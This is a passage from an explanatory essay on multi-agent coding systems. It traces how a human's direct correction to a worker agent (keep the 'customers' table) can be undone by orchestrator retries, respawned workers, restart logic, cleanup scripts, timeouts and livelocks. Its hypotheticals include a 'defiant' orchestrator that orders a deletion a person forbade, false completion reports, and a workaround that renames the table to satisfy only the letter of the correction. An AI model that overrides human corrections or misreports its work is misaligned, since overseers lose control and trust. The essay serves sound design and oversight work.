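# When a worker agent obeys a human correction that its orchestrator contradicts

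## A worker with two sources of instructions

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with software tools. It reads its instructions, runs a command or edits a file, reads the output and picks the next step. For bigger jobs, developers often put one agent in charge of several others. This agent, the orchestrator, holds the overall plan, assigns tasks to the other agents and combines their results. An agent that carries out one of those tasks is a worker, though products call it a subagent, a child agent or a teammate. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both programming tools, can work this way.

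In some of these systems a person can also talk to a worker directly, which gives the worker two sources of instructions. The two usually agree, but people tend to step in when they think the plan is wrong, and telling one worker does not by itself change the plan. A direct correction is an instruction that an authorised human gives a worker, without going through the orchestrator, to stop or change its task. A contrary order is an instruction from the orchestrator that conflicts with a direct correction, whether or not the orchestrator knows of the correction. What happens to the correction after the worker has obeyed it? If the outcome is often bad, should people have to send every correction through the orchestrator?

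Most public information about how current products handle this comes from vendors' documentation. Documentation describes how a vendor intends a product to behave, which may differ from how it behaves when tested. It also changes from month to month, so the date of a version matters.

### What the orchestrator and the worker know of each other

An orchestrator starts a worker by writing it a brief, the instructions for its task. In Claude Code, a new worker cannot see the orchestrator's conversation with the user or the files the orchestrator has read, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* (version of 23 November 2026). The worker starts with its own standing instructions, the brief and, in most cases, the project's shared instruction files and a snapshot of the state of the code. Anthropic tells developers that the brief is the only content they pass from orchestrator to worker,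 so it must include any decision the worker needs. If a user told the orchestrator earlier that the billing system depends on a particular table, and the orchestrator left that out of the brief, the worker will not know.

As an exception, Claude Code can start a worker as a "fork", with a copy of the whole conversation so far. Even then, only the fork's final result comes back.

Workers' conversations are deliberately kept separate from the orchestrator's. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long job fills that window with search results and logs. When the window is nearly full, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary, and Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, in its version of 23 November 2026, warns that detailed instructions from early on may be lost. Giving a worker its own context keeps most of this material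 out of the orchestrator's. A worker can also run on a cheaper model or with fewer tools, and several can run in parallel, which is the use that OpenAI's *Multi-agent* recommends in its version of 10 September 2026. An orchestrator that read every worker's full conversation would lose much of the benefit of separating them.

A Claude Code worker returns its result, usually a summary, and its individual tool calls stay in its own context. In an experimental Claude Code feature that is off by default, a lead agent directs a team of workers. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, in the version of 24 October 2026, says people can message any worker directly to add instructions or redirect its approach. When a worker stops, the lead gets a notification with the worker's final answer. Agents can also message one another, and many share a task list. Anthropic describes no channel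 that copies a person's direct message to the lead, so as far as the documentation shows, the lead relies on the worker to mention a correction.

Codex instead sends corrections mainly through the orchestrator. OpenAI's *Subagents* (version of 17 June 2026) says a person can open a worker's thread and inspect it, but advises asking the main agent to steer or stop the worker. The orchestrator then knows about the correction because it delivers it. However, when a worker needs permission for an action, the request can appear on the person's screen with the worker's name on it, and the person can make a small, direct correction by refusing.

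### The customers table

Take an invented company that is moving its customer records to a new table. The orchestrator has divided the job into four tasks:

- T1 copies the table "customers" to "customers_v2".
- T2 deletes "customers".
- T3 renames "customers_v2" to "customers".
- T4 runs the tests.

Worker A has T1 and T2, worker B has T3, and worker C has T4. A database normally won't rename a table to a name that another table still has, so B cannot do T3 until A has done T2, and C has nothing worth testing until B has finished.

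After A finishes T1, a person who has been watching opens A's conversation and tells A not to delete "customers", because billing still reads it. A obeys, but the orchestrator's plan still requires the deletion.

None of the three behaved badly. The orchestrator made a sensible plan from what it knew, the person knew something it didn't, and A did what an authorised human asked.

A's conduct is an instance of corrigibility, which is an agent's disposition to accept correction or shutdown by authorised humans and not to undermine it. An agent that stops deleting a table when told to, but then schedules the deletion for midnight, is not corrigible, because it has undermined the correction it accepted. Formal accounts add further conditions, but this definition is enough to describe A. It is not enough to describe the system A belongs to, because other agents in that system could delete the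 table even if A is perfectly corrigible.

### How a correction reaches a running worker

Whether A's obedience saves the table depends first on timing. An agent works in turns, each of which starts with a message and runs for as many steps as the agent needs to return an answer. Many of those steps are tool calls, which are single uses of a tool, such as one command to the database. A may well do T1 and T2 in the same turn. A person who wants to prevent T2 can interrupt that turn, send a message that A reads during it, or send one that A reads only after it ends.

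A person can halt an agent's turn in Claude Code by pressing Escape, which cancels the running tool call and leaves the agent waiting for its next instruction. The same key works on a team worker when the person has its conversation open. Cancelling a call does not undo what it has already done, so Escape may come too late if the command to delete the table has reached the database.

The second method is usually called steering. According to GitHub's documentation for its Copilot software development kit, in the version of 27 July 2026, the software holds the message until just before the next request to the language model, then inserts it into the conversation as a new user message. If the agent has already committed to a tool call, that call completes first. If the turn ends before the software can insert the message, the message moves to the queue for the next turn. GitHub therefore calls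 steering "best-effort". Claude Code does much the same. A message typed during tool calls reaches the agent as soon as those calls finish, within the same turn. Anthropic's *Interactive mode*, in the version of 25 November 2026, adds that the message stays grey on the screen until the agent starts responding to it.

With queueing, the agent finishes the whole turn before it sees the message. GitHub recommends queueing for follow-up work and steering for corrections. Suppose the person types the warning while A's copy is still running. If A issues the deletion as a separate tool call, a steering message reaches A after the copy and before the deletion. If A has put both commands into one script, the steering message arrives after "customers" is gone, and only an interruption might have saved it. A queued message arrives after T2 in both cases, too late to prevent the deletion.

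Products differ on whether a person's message steers or queues by default. The Copilot development kit queues it. Copilot's command-line tool treats everything a person types during a task as steering and has no separate queue, at least in the version of 30 May 2026. In Codex, Enter steers and Tab queues, according to OpenAI's *Codex CLI features* (version of 3 June 2026). In Kimi Code, a similar tool from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, Enter queues and Ctrl+S steers, according to Moonshot AI's *Interaction and Input* (copy of 15 June 2026, from a web host that may not be the company's own). A person used to Codex could therefore press Enter in Kimi Code and queue an urgent correction by mistake.

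In Claude Code, a person who has a worker's conversation open can press Ctrl+Enter to make the worker read a message without waiting for its current command to finish. Anthropic explains that a command that can move to the background does so and keeps running. This is convenient for a long test run but risky for a deletion, which continues even after A reads "do not delete."

The GitHub, OpenAI and Moonshot instructions describe a person's messages to their own session. Only Anthropic's extend direct messages to workers under an orchestrator, so they most closely match A's situation. The orchestrator has similar powers over workers. For example, OpenAI's multi-agent feature gives its main agent tools to message and interrupt them.

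### Three records of one job

Suppose the message arrives in time. We can describe the state of the job as three records: the orchestrator's plan, A's instructions (the brief plus everything A has heard since), and the database itself. The records agree when A would bring the database to the next state in the plan by following its instructions.

| Moment | Orchestrator's plan | A's instructions | Database | Do they agree? |
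|---|---|---|---|---|
| A receives its brief | A copies and deletes, B renames, C tests | Copy "customers", then delete it | "customers" | Yes |
| A has finished T1 | Unchanged | Delete "customers" | Both tables | Yes |
| A has read the correction | Unchanged | Keep "customers" | Both tables | No: the plan requires a deletion that A must not carry out |
| A has stopped, with T2 undone | Unchanged until A reports | Keep "customers" | Both tables | No, and B's task still depends on the deletion |

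Before the correction, the orchestrator's information lags behind the database because A may report nothing until it has finished. That delay is harmless while A's work is bringing the database to the state the plan calls for. After the correction, A is working toward a different state, and waiting will not resolve the mismatch. The orchestrator now has a stale plan, one that no longer matches the instructions in force or the state of the work. Only A, of the four agents, has received the correction, and B and C have briefs that the orchestrator wrote from the old plan.

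The orchestrator cannot settle the disagreement by checking the database. It will find the same two tables side by side whether A has not done T2 yet or must never do it, so T2 will look like an unfinished task. The prohibition and the reason for it appear only in A's conversation and are otherwise known only to the person who typed them.

The correction could easily be lost from A's conversation. Claude Code summarises a worker's conversation when its context fills up, as it does with the orchestrator's, and a replacement for A would normally start without A's conversation. Anthropic advises putting lasting rules in the project's instruction files, which most new workers load when they start. That would help keep the correction in place after A is gone, but someone has to think of doing it, and a person who has just stopped a deletion may reasonably feel that the job is done.

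Deleting "customers" by mistake would also do more harm than keeping it by mistake. Claude Code takes a snapshot of a file before editing it so that a user can undo the edit, but Anthropic notes that this does not work for actions on databases and other remote systems. While "customers" exists, the conflict between the plan and A's instructions causes some delay and confusion, but once any agent deletes it, the company needs a backup to restore it.

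### The uninformed orchestrator and the defiant one

Now suppose the orchestrator tells A to delete "customers" and finish the task. This order contradicts the human's correction, and two quite different kinds of orchestrator could have sent it.

An uninformed orchestrator does not know about the correction. It has found a task undone and wants A to complete it. It may be as corrigible as A, in which case it would drop T2 and make a new plan if it learned of the person's instruction from a source it could trust. A defiant orchestrator knows that an authorised person has forbidden the deletion and orders it anyway, perhaps because it sees no other way to reach T4.

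The worker cannot tell which kind of orchestrator it is dealing with, because both would send the same words. In Claude Code, workers treat messages from the agent that launched them as normal task direction, including changes of course, so the order looks routine in either case. This does not settle whose message should prevail. Someone with access to the orchestrator can find out which kind it is by giving it the correction in a form that clearly comes from the human and watching what it orders next.

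Real cases can fall between the two. Suppose the person had stopped A instead of talking to it. If the orchestrator then sends A a message, Claude Code blocks it and reports that the agent was cancelled. The report shows the orchestrator that something stopped A, but not that billing reads the table.

A more awkward case arises if A reports back that the user told it to keep "customers". Claude Code delivers a worker's result under a header stating that any instructions or approval claims inside it are the worker's own words and carry no authority from the user. A worker may have read a web page or file in which somebody planted instructions for the orchestrator, and the header is meant to stop those from passing as the user's wishes. But it applies equally to a genuine correction that a worker relays honestly, so the orchestrator learns of the correction without proof that a person gave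 it.

If the orchestrator orders the deletion at that point, it seems careless. Calling it uninformed would be too kind, and calling it defiant would claim too much. The sensible course is to ask the person, since that takes one message and the deletion may be permanent. It also matters that A is relaying a request for less action. If the orchestrator wrongly believes that the person said "please don't delete this", it mostly loses time, whereas wrongly believing a claim of approval may do damage.

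Better reporting fixes an uninformed orchestrator but not a defiant one. Stopping a defiant orchestrator requires putting the deletion out of its reach, for instance with a database permission that neither A nor any other worker holds. If a log shows a person saying "keep it", a worker complying and the orchestrator ordering the deletion, that is not evidence of defiance until someone has checked what was in the orchestrator's context when it gave the order.

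## How the orchestrator undoes a correction by retrying or replacing the worker

A has kept "customers", as the person asked, and ends its turn by reporting "copied, not deleted". The report is accurate but doesn't mention the person. The orchestrator checks it against a plan where T2 is still due and concludes that A failed at half of its task.

This reading is reasonable because workers often leave tasks half done when a command times out, a database refuses a connection or the model ends its turn too early, and A could have written the same three words after any of these. Trying again fixes many such problems. A retry is another attempt at a task that the orchestrator regards as failed or unfinished. Here the orchestrator can send A the order again, resume A (restart a stopped or finished worker with its earlier conversation intact), or respawn the worker (create a new one for the same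 task, normally without the earlier worker's conversation).

### Sending A the order again

Suppose A is idle but still open, and the orchestrator writes, "The deletion is outstanding. Please delete 'customers' and confirm." A's context now contains the person's "do not delete" and a later order to delete, so A can at least notice the conflict. If A gives the person priority, it refuses or asks, and the table isn't deleted. But the order doesn't rule out that the person and the orchestrator have since talked and sorted out the billing problem, so A might take it as a sign that they have.

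Repeating the order adds to the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that A has a 5% chance of giving in to each order, independently of the others. The chance that "customers" survives *n* orders is then 0.95ⁿ, which is about 60% after ten orders and 36% after twenty. Real attempts would not be independent, since a model that has refused once may keep refusing, or may start to treat the orchestrator's persistence as confirmation. Still, a limit on retries clearly matters, and so does the wording of A's refusal. A bare "not deleted" invites another attempt, but adding "because the user told me billing still reads it" gives the orchestrator a reason to stop and ask.

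A long exchange also fills A's context, and the summary that replaces it may leave the correction out.

### Resuming A from its transcript

If A has finished or somebody has stopped it, the system can reload the saved conversation and carry on. The reloaded conversation normally includes the correction. Restarting A with "Continue" creates no conflict, because the person's message is still A's latest instruction about the table, but "Continue, and delete 'customers'" creates the same conflict as sending the order again.

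A resumed worker has only the information in its transcript. If the person pressed Escape and typed nothing, the transcript may show an interruption but no instruction to keep the table, and A could finish the deletion in good faith when told to continue. The transcript may also lack a message that was still queued when A stopped. Anyone who wants a correction to still apply after a resume should therefore put it in words and check that the worker has read it.

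### Respawning the worker with the original brief

Now suppose the orchestrator replaces A with a new worker, D, and gives it A's original brief for T1 and T2. D finds that "customers_v2" already exists in the database. It checks that the rows match, treats the copy as done and deletes "customers".

D followed the only instructions it received, which came from the orchestrator it is supposed to obey. D may be as corrigible as A and would have stopped for the same message. Training workers to be more obedient to humans would not have saved the table, because the person's message went to A and never reached D.

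A careful orchestrator can even make the deletion happen sooner. After reading A's report, it might improve D's brief by adding that the copy is done and only the deletion remains. D then goes straight to T2. Starting D as a fork, with a copy of the orchestrator's conversation, would not help either, because that conversation never included the correction.

D might still leave the table in place. It could search the code before deleting anything, find that billing reads "customers", and ask. A rule in the project's instruction files could also stop it, or it could lack the database permission to delete the table.

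The old worker may also still be running when the new one starts. In *Subagent is stuck immediately in Stopped state*, a 2026 thread on the support forum of the code editor Cursor, users complained that workers showed as "Stopped" while the main agent waited for them. A reply on Cursor's behalf said the label was usually wrong and the worker was still running. It advised users not to interrupt, because that could create a duplicate worker. In the customers example, A could be keeping the table as instructed while its duplicate deletes it.

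| Orchestrator's response | Is the correction in the worker's context? | Does "customers" survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Sends A the order again | Yes, unless a summary has dropped it | Only if A puts the person's message above the newer order |
| Resumes A from its transcript | Yes, if the person put it in words and A read it | Probably, if the message is only "continue"; a renewed order to delete creates the same conflict as above |
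| Respawns the worker with the original brief | No | Probably not, unless something outside the brief prevents the deletion |

### What triggers a retry in published systems

Some systems use fixed code to decide when to retry, some use a language model, and some use both. *AnovaX* (Sinha, 2026) describes a desktop voice assistant that uses both. Each type of worker has a fixed number of retries. The one that opens web pages gets two, because network faults are often temporary. The one that types gets none, because Sinha considers repeating a half-successful keypress worse than failing. The same reasoning would also count against retrying deletions automatically.

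AnovaX, though, continues after its retries run out. If an essential step fails, it passes the user's original goal and a record of the failure to a recovery loop, where a language model proposes new actions for up to six rounds. Sinha designed this loop to finish the goal "without another round-trip to the user." That is sensible when a step fails because an application isn't installed, but not when it fails because the user forbade it. AnovaX's workers are mostly short routines that nobody talks to, so the problem is unlikely to arise there in this form. In a system where people do talk to workers, a recovery loop like this would receive the goal and the failure but not the correction, so its model would propose another way to delete the table.

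AnovaX has one safeguard that would carry over well. A filter written in ordinary code checks every plan, including those from the recovery loop, and rejects any that uses a tool outside an approved list or contains a forbidden keyword. The keyword stays forbidden for every later attempt, whichever worker makes it.

*PublicAgent* (Montazeri, Feng and Sha, 2025) describes a system that answers questions from public datasets. Its orchestrator repeats a step after a temporary failure and reconsiders earlier stages if it finds a persistent mismatch. A human correction is neither of these, but in the customers example the orchestrator could read A's report, "Copied, not deleted", as either one. If it treated the report as a mismatch, it would go back over the plan and might discover that T2 was the problem. If it treated the report as a temporary failure, it would order the deletion again.

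Much more detailed rules come from Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026), in *An open-source spec for Codex orchestration*, who describe Symphony, OpenAI's design for assigning an agent to every open ticket in a project tracker. The component that starts and stops workers is a conventional program with fixed rules. In the draft of 27 April 2026, its defaults are as follows:

- If a worker ends a turn and its ticket is still active, it starts another turn in the same conversation, up to a limit of 20.
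- If a worker exits normally, the program waits about one second, checks the ticket and starts a new session if the ticket is still active.
- If a worker crashes, the program retries after 10 seconds and doubles the delay after each further failure, up to five minutes.
- If a worker shows no activity for five minutes, the program kills it and schedules a retry.

Suppose the migration were a single Symphony ticket and the person told the worker to keep "customers". The worker obeys and ends its turn, but the ticket is still marked "In Progress", so the worker takes another turn. The correction stays in the conversation because later turns add only brief guidance and do not repeat the task. Once the worker has used up its turns and exited, the program can start a new session with the full task prompt. The worker's context then no longer includes the correction, although no person or model decided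 to overrule it.

Changing the ticket can keep Symphony from undoing a correction. Symphony stops a run when the ticket moves to a closed or inactive state, and workers can usually change their own tickets, for example to "Human Review". Symphony also builds the task prompt from the ticket's fields, including its description, so editing the description changes what the next worker reads. A remark typed to the current worker doesn't stop the run or change the next worker's prompt.

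### OpenClaw's recovery after a restart

In OpenClaw, an open-source system for running AI agents, an interrupted worker can resume without any decision by the orchestrator. If the Gateway, the server process that OpenClaw's agents run through, restarts while workers are busy, it automatically resumes recently interrupted ones from their own transcripts, according to OpenClaw's undated *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping*. A resumed worker keeps its original task and its link to the agent that requested it, and needs no new prompt. OpenClaw also tries to notify the requester that the task has resumed.

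OpenClaw does not resume every interrupted run. By default, it skips runs older than two hours, or older than their configured time limit plus a short grace period if that is longer. After a forced shutdown, the Gateway must also confirm that the worker was running in the previous server process and that no newer run has taken over its session. If a recovery starts but the Gateway fails to record it, the Gateway keeps trying to attach the recovered run to its original task. It stops if someone cancels the task, a newer run replaces it, or the Gateway restarts again.

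Someone who stops A by killing the whole server may therefore find A running again after the restart. If A had read "keep 'customers'" before the shutdown, the transcript should restore that message. If killing the server was the entire correction, A has no record that the stop was deliberate. Cancelling the task leaves a record that the recovery code can act on. The same documentation describes stop commands for this purpose, some of which also cancel a worker's own workers.

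OpenClaw also prevents endless recovery by writing a lasting marker, called a tombstone, to a worker's session if it has to recover that worker repeatedly within a short period. Later restarts no longer resume the worker automatically. An operator can then run maintenance commands to tidy up the task record and clear old recovery flags.

The tombstone is useful against a worker that crashes every time it starts, but it is a poor substitute for a correction. It appears only after repeated recoveries, and the first resumed worker may delete a table before then. It also belongs to one worker's session so, as described, it would not stop an orchestrator from giving the same task to a new worker in a new session.

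### How a cleanup script cut off two conversations

Software that closes finished workers can also interfere with a correction. *We Killed Workers Mid-Thought* (April 2026) describes such a case in One-Shot Orchestra, an add-on for running several Claude Code workers. The report comes from the add-on's own developer and has not been independently confirmed.

Each One-Shot Orchestra worker runs in its own terminal tab. It reads a brief, does the work, writes result.json, posts a sign-off to a shared chat and then waits. A separate cleanup script watched for the result file, allowed thirty seconds for the sign-off and then killed the worker's process. In two cases, a user saw that the worker was done and typed a follow-up message into its tab. The script killed both workers while they were answering. It treated the result file as proof that a worker was finished, but the file showed only that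 the worker had completed its original task.

The makers fixed this in version 0.16.1 by adding a check after the thirty-second wait. The script measures the worker's processor use for three seconds. By their figures, an idle session uses about 1% and a session generating an answer about 35%, so they set the threshold at roughly 17%. If use is above that, the script leaves the tab open and posts a notice that the user must close it. They considered having each worker keep a "busy" file, but the script would never close a worker that failed to remove its file. They also rejected watching the transcript files, which several workers keep in one shared folder, and reading Claude Code's internal state, which could change with every release.

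Processor use is a rough guide to whether a person is still involved. A person reading an answer or typing a long correction uses very little of the worker's processor time, so the script could still kill their session. A model waiting for a slow reply from a server might also look idle. The script checks only once, and it still kills any worker that times out before writing a result, even if a person is talking to it. The makers give no figures on how often the new check is correct.

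The new rule leaves a bigger gap for corrections. The users in this incident were asking follow-up questions, and the post's example is a request to check another part of the code. Suppose instead that A had written "copy complete, ready to delete" to its result file, and the person had then told it to keep "customers". Under the new rule, A's window stays open and A can agree. But the orchestrator still receives the result file, which A wrote before the correction, and can order another worker to do the deletion while the person and A are still talking.

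### Making a stop permanent in Erlang and Kubernetes

Programmers had to deal with unwanted restarts long before language models. Erlang, a programming language often used for systems that must keep running, has processes called supervisors that restart other processes, called their children. A supervisor has a list of specifications for how to start each child and when to restart it. As Erlang's *Supervisor Behaviour* explains, it always restarts a "permanent" child, never restarts a "temporary" one, and restarts a "transient" one only after an abnormal exit.

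A supervisor restarts a permanent child that something else kills, but leaves the child down if someone asks the supervisor itself to terminate it. A developer reported this difference in *Why doesn't a Supervisor worker gets auto-restarted after `Supervisor.terminate_child`*, a forum thread about Elixir, a language that shares Erlang's supervisors. Another user explained that the specifications describe the desired state of the application, and that terminating a child through the supervisor changes that state.

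According to Erlang's *supervisor behaviour (stdlib v8.0.4)*, a supervisor keeps the specification of a terminated child unless the child is temporary, and can restart the child later. Removing the specification takes a separate command, and the specification still returns if it was on the supervisor's original list and the supervisor itself restarts. An orchestrator that hears of a correction can similarly lose it if it keeps the correction only in its conversation and a later summary leaves it out.

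Erlang also limits repeated restarts. By default, if more than one restart happens within five seconds, the supervisor shuts down all its children and then itself, and the supervisor above it handles the failure. Someone who kept killing one child from outside could therefore shut down healthy children too. Like OpenClaw's tombstone, this limit stops a pointless loop, but the supervisor still doesn't distinguish between a child that keeps crashing and one that a person is deliberately stopping.

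Kubernetes, which runs software across many machines, applies the idea of a desired state more broadly. Its controllers compare the current state with the desired state and keep acting to make the current state match. Kubernetes' *Controllers* likens them to a thermostat regulating the temperature of a room. One controller, the ReplicaSet, maintains a set number of identical pods, the units in which Kubernetes runs programs. If an engineer asks for three pods and then deletes one, the ReplicaSet creates another.

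A ReplicaSet replaces a deleted pod whatever the reason for the deletion, according to Kubernetes' *ReplicaSet* (undated, covering version 1.35). If an engineer removes a pod from the set to debug it, the ReplicaSet replaces that one too, unless the engineer changes the number of pods. The replacement comes from a stored template, so it has none of the changes that somebody made by hand to the old pod. D likewise starts from the brief and lacks everything A heard afterwards.

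If an engineer gives a ReplicaSet a new template, existing pods keep running as they were, and only new ones follow it. Similarly, an edit to the brief changes what D will do but not what A is already doing. A person who wants to protect "customers" from both A and D needs to message A and edit the brief.

### What carries over to language-model orchestrators

The main lesson from both systems is that a stop lasts only if it reaches whatever decides on replacements. A direct correction often reaches only worker A, which obeys it, but the orchestrator still has the deletion in its plan, much as a supervisor still has the specification of a child process killed from outside. The correction should also be stored where it will survive a restart of the orchestrator.

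The comparison has limits. In *The Kubernetes Control Loop Changed the Question*, Fussell (2026) points out that a developer writes the rules of a Kubernetes control loop in advance, while an agent adds a probabilistic decision. Fussell co-founded the software company Diagrid, which published the piece on its blog, but the distinction is sound. A ReplicaSet configured for two pods works to keep two running. A language-model orchestrator might retry T2 on one occasion and ask the person on another. It might also give T2 to B, or delete the table itself if it has the tools.

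The orchestrator's desired state is also harder to change, because it has no single number or list to edit. The need to delete "customers" follows from the user's request, the plan and B's brief as well as from T2. If someone removes only T2 from the task list, B will try the rename and fail because the name is taken. The orchestrator could then conclude again that "customers" must be deleted, whereas an Erlang supervisor can't work out that it needs a child someone has removed.

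The same flexibility can also protect the table. If A reports "not deleted, because the user says billing still reads it", a language model, unlike a ReplicaSet, can infer why another attempt would be a mistake, even if its developers never planned for this case. But this only works if A includes the reason and the orchestrator gives it enough weight each time it considers T2.

The orchestrator isn't always what restarts a worker. OpenClaw's Gateway and Symphony's program resume workers by fixed rules, so a correction that the orchestrator has understood may still not reach the code that does the restarting. That code needs a signal it can recognise. Kotliarskyi and colleagues give Symphony separate end states for runs that succeed, fail, time out, stall or end because the ticket changed, since each calls for different treatment, but there is no end state for runs in which a person told the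 worker to leave part of the task undone. A worker that obeys such an instruction and exits normally counts as having succeeded, and if its ticket is still active, the program can send another worker to do the part it left out.

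## How plans become incoherent and agents end up waiting for each other

Now suppose the orchestrator doesn't retry anything. A has kept "customers" and ended its turn, and the orchestrator marks T2 complete. It might have skimmed A's report, or A might have written "finished" because it had done everything it was still allowed to do. Nobody is still trying to delete the table, so the correction is safe for now. But the plan now lists T2 as complete when it isn't, and T3 and T4 both depend on T2.

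### From a false completion to a false report

Marking T2 complete unblocks T3. According to Anthropic's documentation of 24 October 2026, a worker in Claude Code's agent teams can't claim a task until the tasks it depends on are complete, and the software then unblocks the task automatically. Anthropic describes no built-in check that the work on a task marked complete was done, although developers can add one.

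B therefore starts T3 and tries to rename "customers_v2" to "customers". The rename fails because another table still has that name. This error is useful, and it appears within seconds. The plan was already stale, but it was consistent until now. It now lists "customers" as both gone and in the way, so no state of the database could satisfy all of it. A careful orchestrator would ask why T2 left the table in place. A less careful one might let B work around the error. B could rename the old table to "customers_old", which obeys the words "do not delete" but leaves billing reading a table with a different structure.

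T4 can also go wrong in a way that is much harder to notice. Suppose B wrongly reports success, or the orchestrator treats the failed rename as a minor problem and starts C anyway. C runs its tests against "customers", which is still the old table, and they pass because that table has worked for years. The orchestrator then correctly tells the user that all tests passed, but wrongly says that the migration is complete. The company's software keeps using the old table, so new customers are missing from "customers_v2". The mistake may go unnoticed for weeks, until someone switches billing to the new table and finds records missing.

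The two errors differ because the rename can't succeed unless "customers" is gone, whereas the tests only need a table with the right name. In general, a false report of completion is exposed at the first later step that can't succeed unless the work was done. If there is no such step, the error ends up in the final report. C's tests would be safer if they checked for something only the new table has, such as a new column.

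Other agents may not catch the error either. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,500 runs across 488 scenarios in which agents worked for different people or organisations. It found no run in which an agent checked another agent's factual claim against a source. Agents that did notice a contradiction often carried on anyway. In one simulated security incident, an analyst agent saw that its lead had isolated the wrong machine and objected, but the lead refused to change course. The analyst listed the wrong machine as the isolated one in its final record, but named the compromised machine in its notes.

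*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar case in which a chain of agents estimated a probability. The later agents gave a confident figure without checking whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence. This is a single case, but C would make the same mistake if it accepted B's claim about the rename without checking it.

### Waiting in a circle

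A might also stop and ask for permission to continue the rest of its work. B is waiting for T2, the orchestrator for A, and A for an answer. This may be a deadlock, in which each party waits for another and none can proceed.

Programmers check for deadlock with a wait-for graph. They draw a point for each party and an arrow from each party to the one it is waiting for. If the arrows form a loop, the parties on the loop are stuck. In the customers example, the arrows are:

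- C → B, because C has nothing worth testing before the rename.
- B → A, because B needs T2.
- Orchestrator → A, because it wants A's result before it does anything else.
- A → whoever can give permission.

Whether the agents are deadlocked depends on whom A has asked. If A has asked the orchestrator, and the orchestrator reads nothing until A delivers a result, the two are waiting for each other. B and C are not part of that loop, but they can't continue until it is broken. If A has asked the person, there is no loop as long as the person is there to answer. But the person may have gone to lunch, expecting the orchestrator to send word when the job is done. Then A is waiting for the person, the person is waiting for the orchestrator, and the orchestrator is waiting for A.

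In 1971 the computer scientists Edward Coffman, Michael Elphick and Arie Shoshani set out four conditions that must all hold for programs sharing resources to deadlock, so removing any one of them prevents deadlock.

| Condition | Meaning | In the customers example |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual exclusion | Only one party can use a resource at a time | Holds: only one table can have the name "customers", and only A has T2 |
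| Hold and wait | A party keeps what it has while waiting for something else | Holds: A keeps T2 while it waits for permission, and the orchestrator keeps control of the plan while it waits for A |
| No preemption | Nobody can take a resource away from the party that has it | Holds only while the orchestrator chooses to wait, since it can usually stop A and reassign T2 |
| Circular wait | The parties wait for one another in a loop | Holds if A has asked the orchestrator, or a person who is waiting for the orchestrator |

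The fit is loose, because Coffman and his co-authors wrote about resources such as memory and devices, while agents mostly wait for messages. The third row also shows that this is not a deadlock in the strict sense, because the orchestrator could end it at any time but sees no reason to.

Claude Code makes a complete standstill less likely than it looks from the graph. When a team worker stops, the lead automatically gets the worker's final answer, so a question from A would reach the lead as soon as A's turn ended. The lead might then mistake the question for a result, which would again cause a false completion. A formal permission request instead appears in the lead's session, where a person has to approve it. Anthropic does not allow another agent to consent on the person's behalf. Someone watching only A's conversation might miss the request.

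A stuck team can also look finished in Claude Code's agent panel. Once every agent is idle, the panel hides their rows after 30 seconds, although the agents remain available. If A asked its question in an ordinary message and then went idle, the panel won't show that A is still waiting for an answer.

An orchestrator can also wait without a loop. If a person closes a Claude Code session and resumes it later, the task list survives, but workers that ran inside the main terminal do not come back. Anthropic warns that the lead may try to message workers that no longer exist. T2 could then stay "in progress" under A's name and block T3, because A is no longer there to finish it. Anthropic recommends having the lead create new workers, but these would start without the correction.

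### What a timeout changes

The usual protection against endless waiting is a timeout. After a set period the orchestrator stops waiting, which breaks the loop by removing its arrow to A. It may also take T2 away from A, which would break the loop on its own by removing the "no preemption" condition.

But the orchestrator can't tell from a timeout whether A crashed, is working slowly or is waiting for an answer about a table it must not delete. Many systems treat all three as failures and respawn the worker, which Symphony does by default after five minutes of inactivity. The table was safe while the agents were stuck, but a new worker with the old brief can delete it.

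A longer timeout only postpones this. It would help more if a waiting worker recorded what it needed and from whom, so that the software could pass the question to a person instead of starting a replacement. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that current agent messaging systems cannot distinguish a pending request from a deadlock.

Their own experiments show another way a timeout can go wrong. To avoid deadlocks, they had an expired wait return a notice instead of an error, so the lead could carry on. Leads routinely submitted their final work before the agents they had contacted replied, and did so more often in larger teams. In one legal task, the lead waited four times and then filed its memorandum while the specialist agent that held a key expert report was still waiting for a third agent. When the specialist tried to send its assessment, the channel to the lead had already closed, so it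 saved the file in a folder. The memorandum still scored 0.95 out of 1. In the customers example, an orchestrator that moved on like this could report the migration complete while A's question went unanswered.

### Livelock

In a livelock, the parties keep acting but repeat the same exchange without progress. Here it would run as follows:

1. The orchestrator orders A to delete "customers".
2. A refuses and says that the user told it to keep the table.
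3. The orchestrator has no proof that a person said this, and its plan still requires the deletion, so it repeats the order.
4. A refuses again, for the same reason.

Neither message gives the other agent a reason to change its mind. A already has an instruction that it ranks above the orchestrator's order, and the orchestrator already has A's explanation and doesn't accept it. Repeating the exchange costs money and adds no information.

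Most methods for detecting deadlock miss this repeated exchange. The wait-for graph has no lasting loop, because each agent soon gets the reply it was waiting for. An inactivity timer never expires, because both agents stay busy. A limit on the number of rounds would work, and so would a rule that stops the exchange if neither the plan nor the database has changed since the last round. When two programs keep colliding because they act at the same moment, engineers often make each wait for a random time. Random delays don't help here, because the two agents still disagree after waiting.

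Even a sensible check can start a livelock. Claude Code can run a developer's script whenever an agent marks a task complete, and the script can block the change and send the agent feedback. A script that looked for "customers" before accepting T2 as complete would catch the false completion described above. But if A tries to close T2 after the correction, the script blocks it and reports that the table still exists. A can neither delete the table nor close the task, so it may keep trying. The feedback has much the same effect as a contrary order from the orchestrator, even though the orchestrator never sent one. To prevent this, the script would also need to let A close T2 when an authorised person has decided to keep the table.

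Shekkizhar and colleagues observed related loops. Some leads kept asking other agents for material after being told it was unavailable, and in growing teams the questions sometimes spread until the whole team was asking and nobody submitted anything. They call the first pattern a deadlock, but it is closer to livelock in the sense used here, because the agents keep sending messages.

### Related failures in current products

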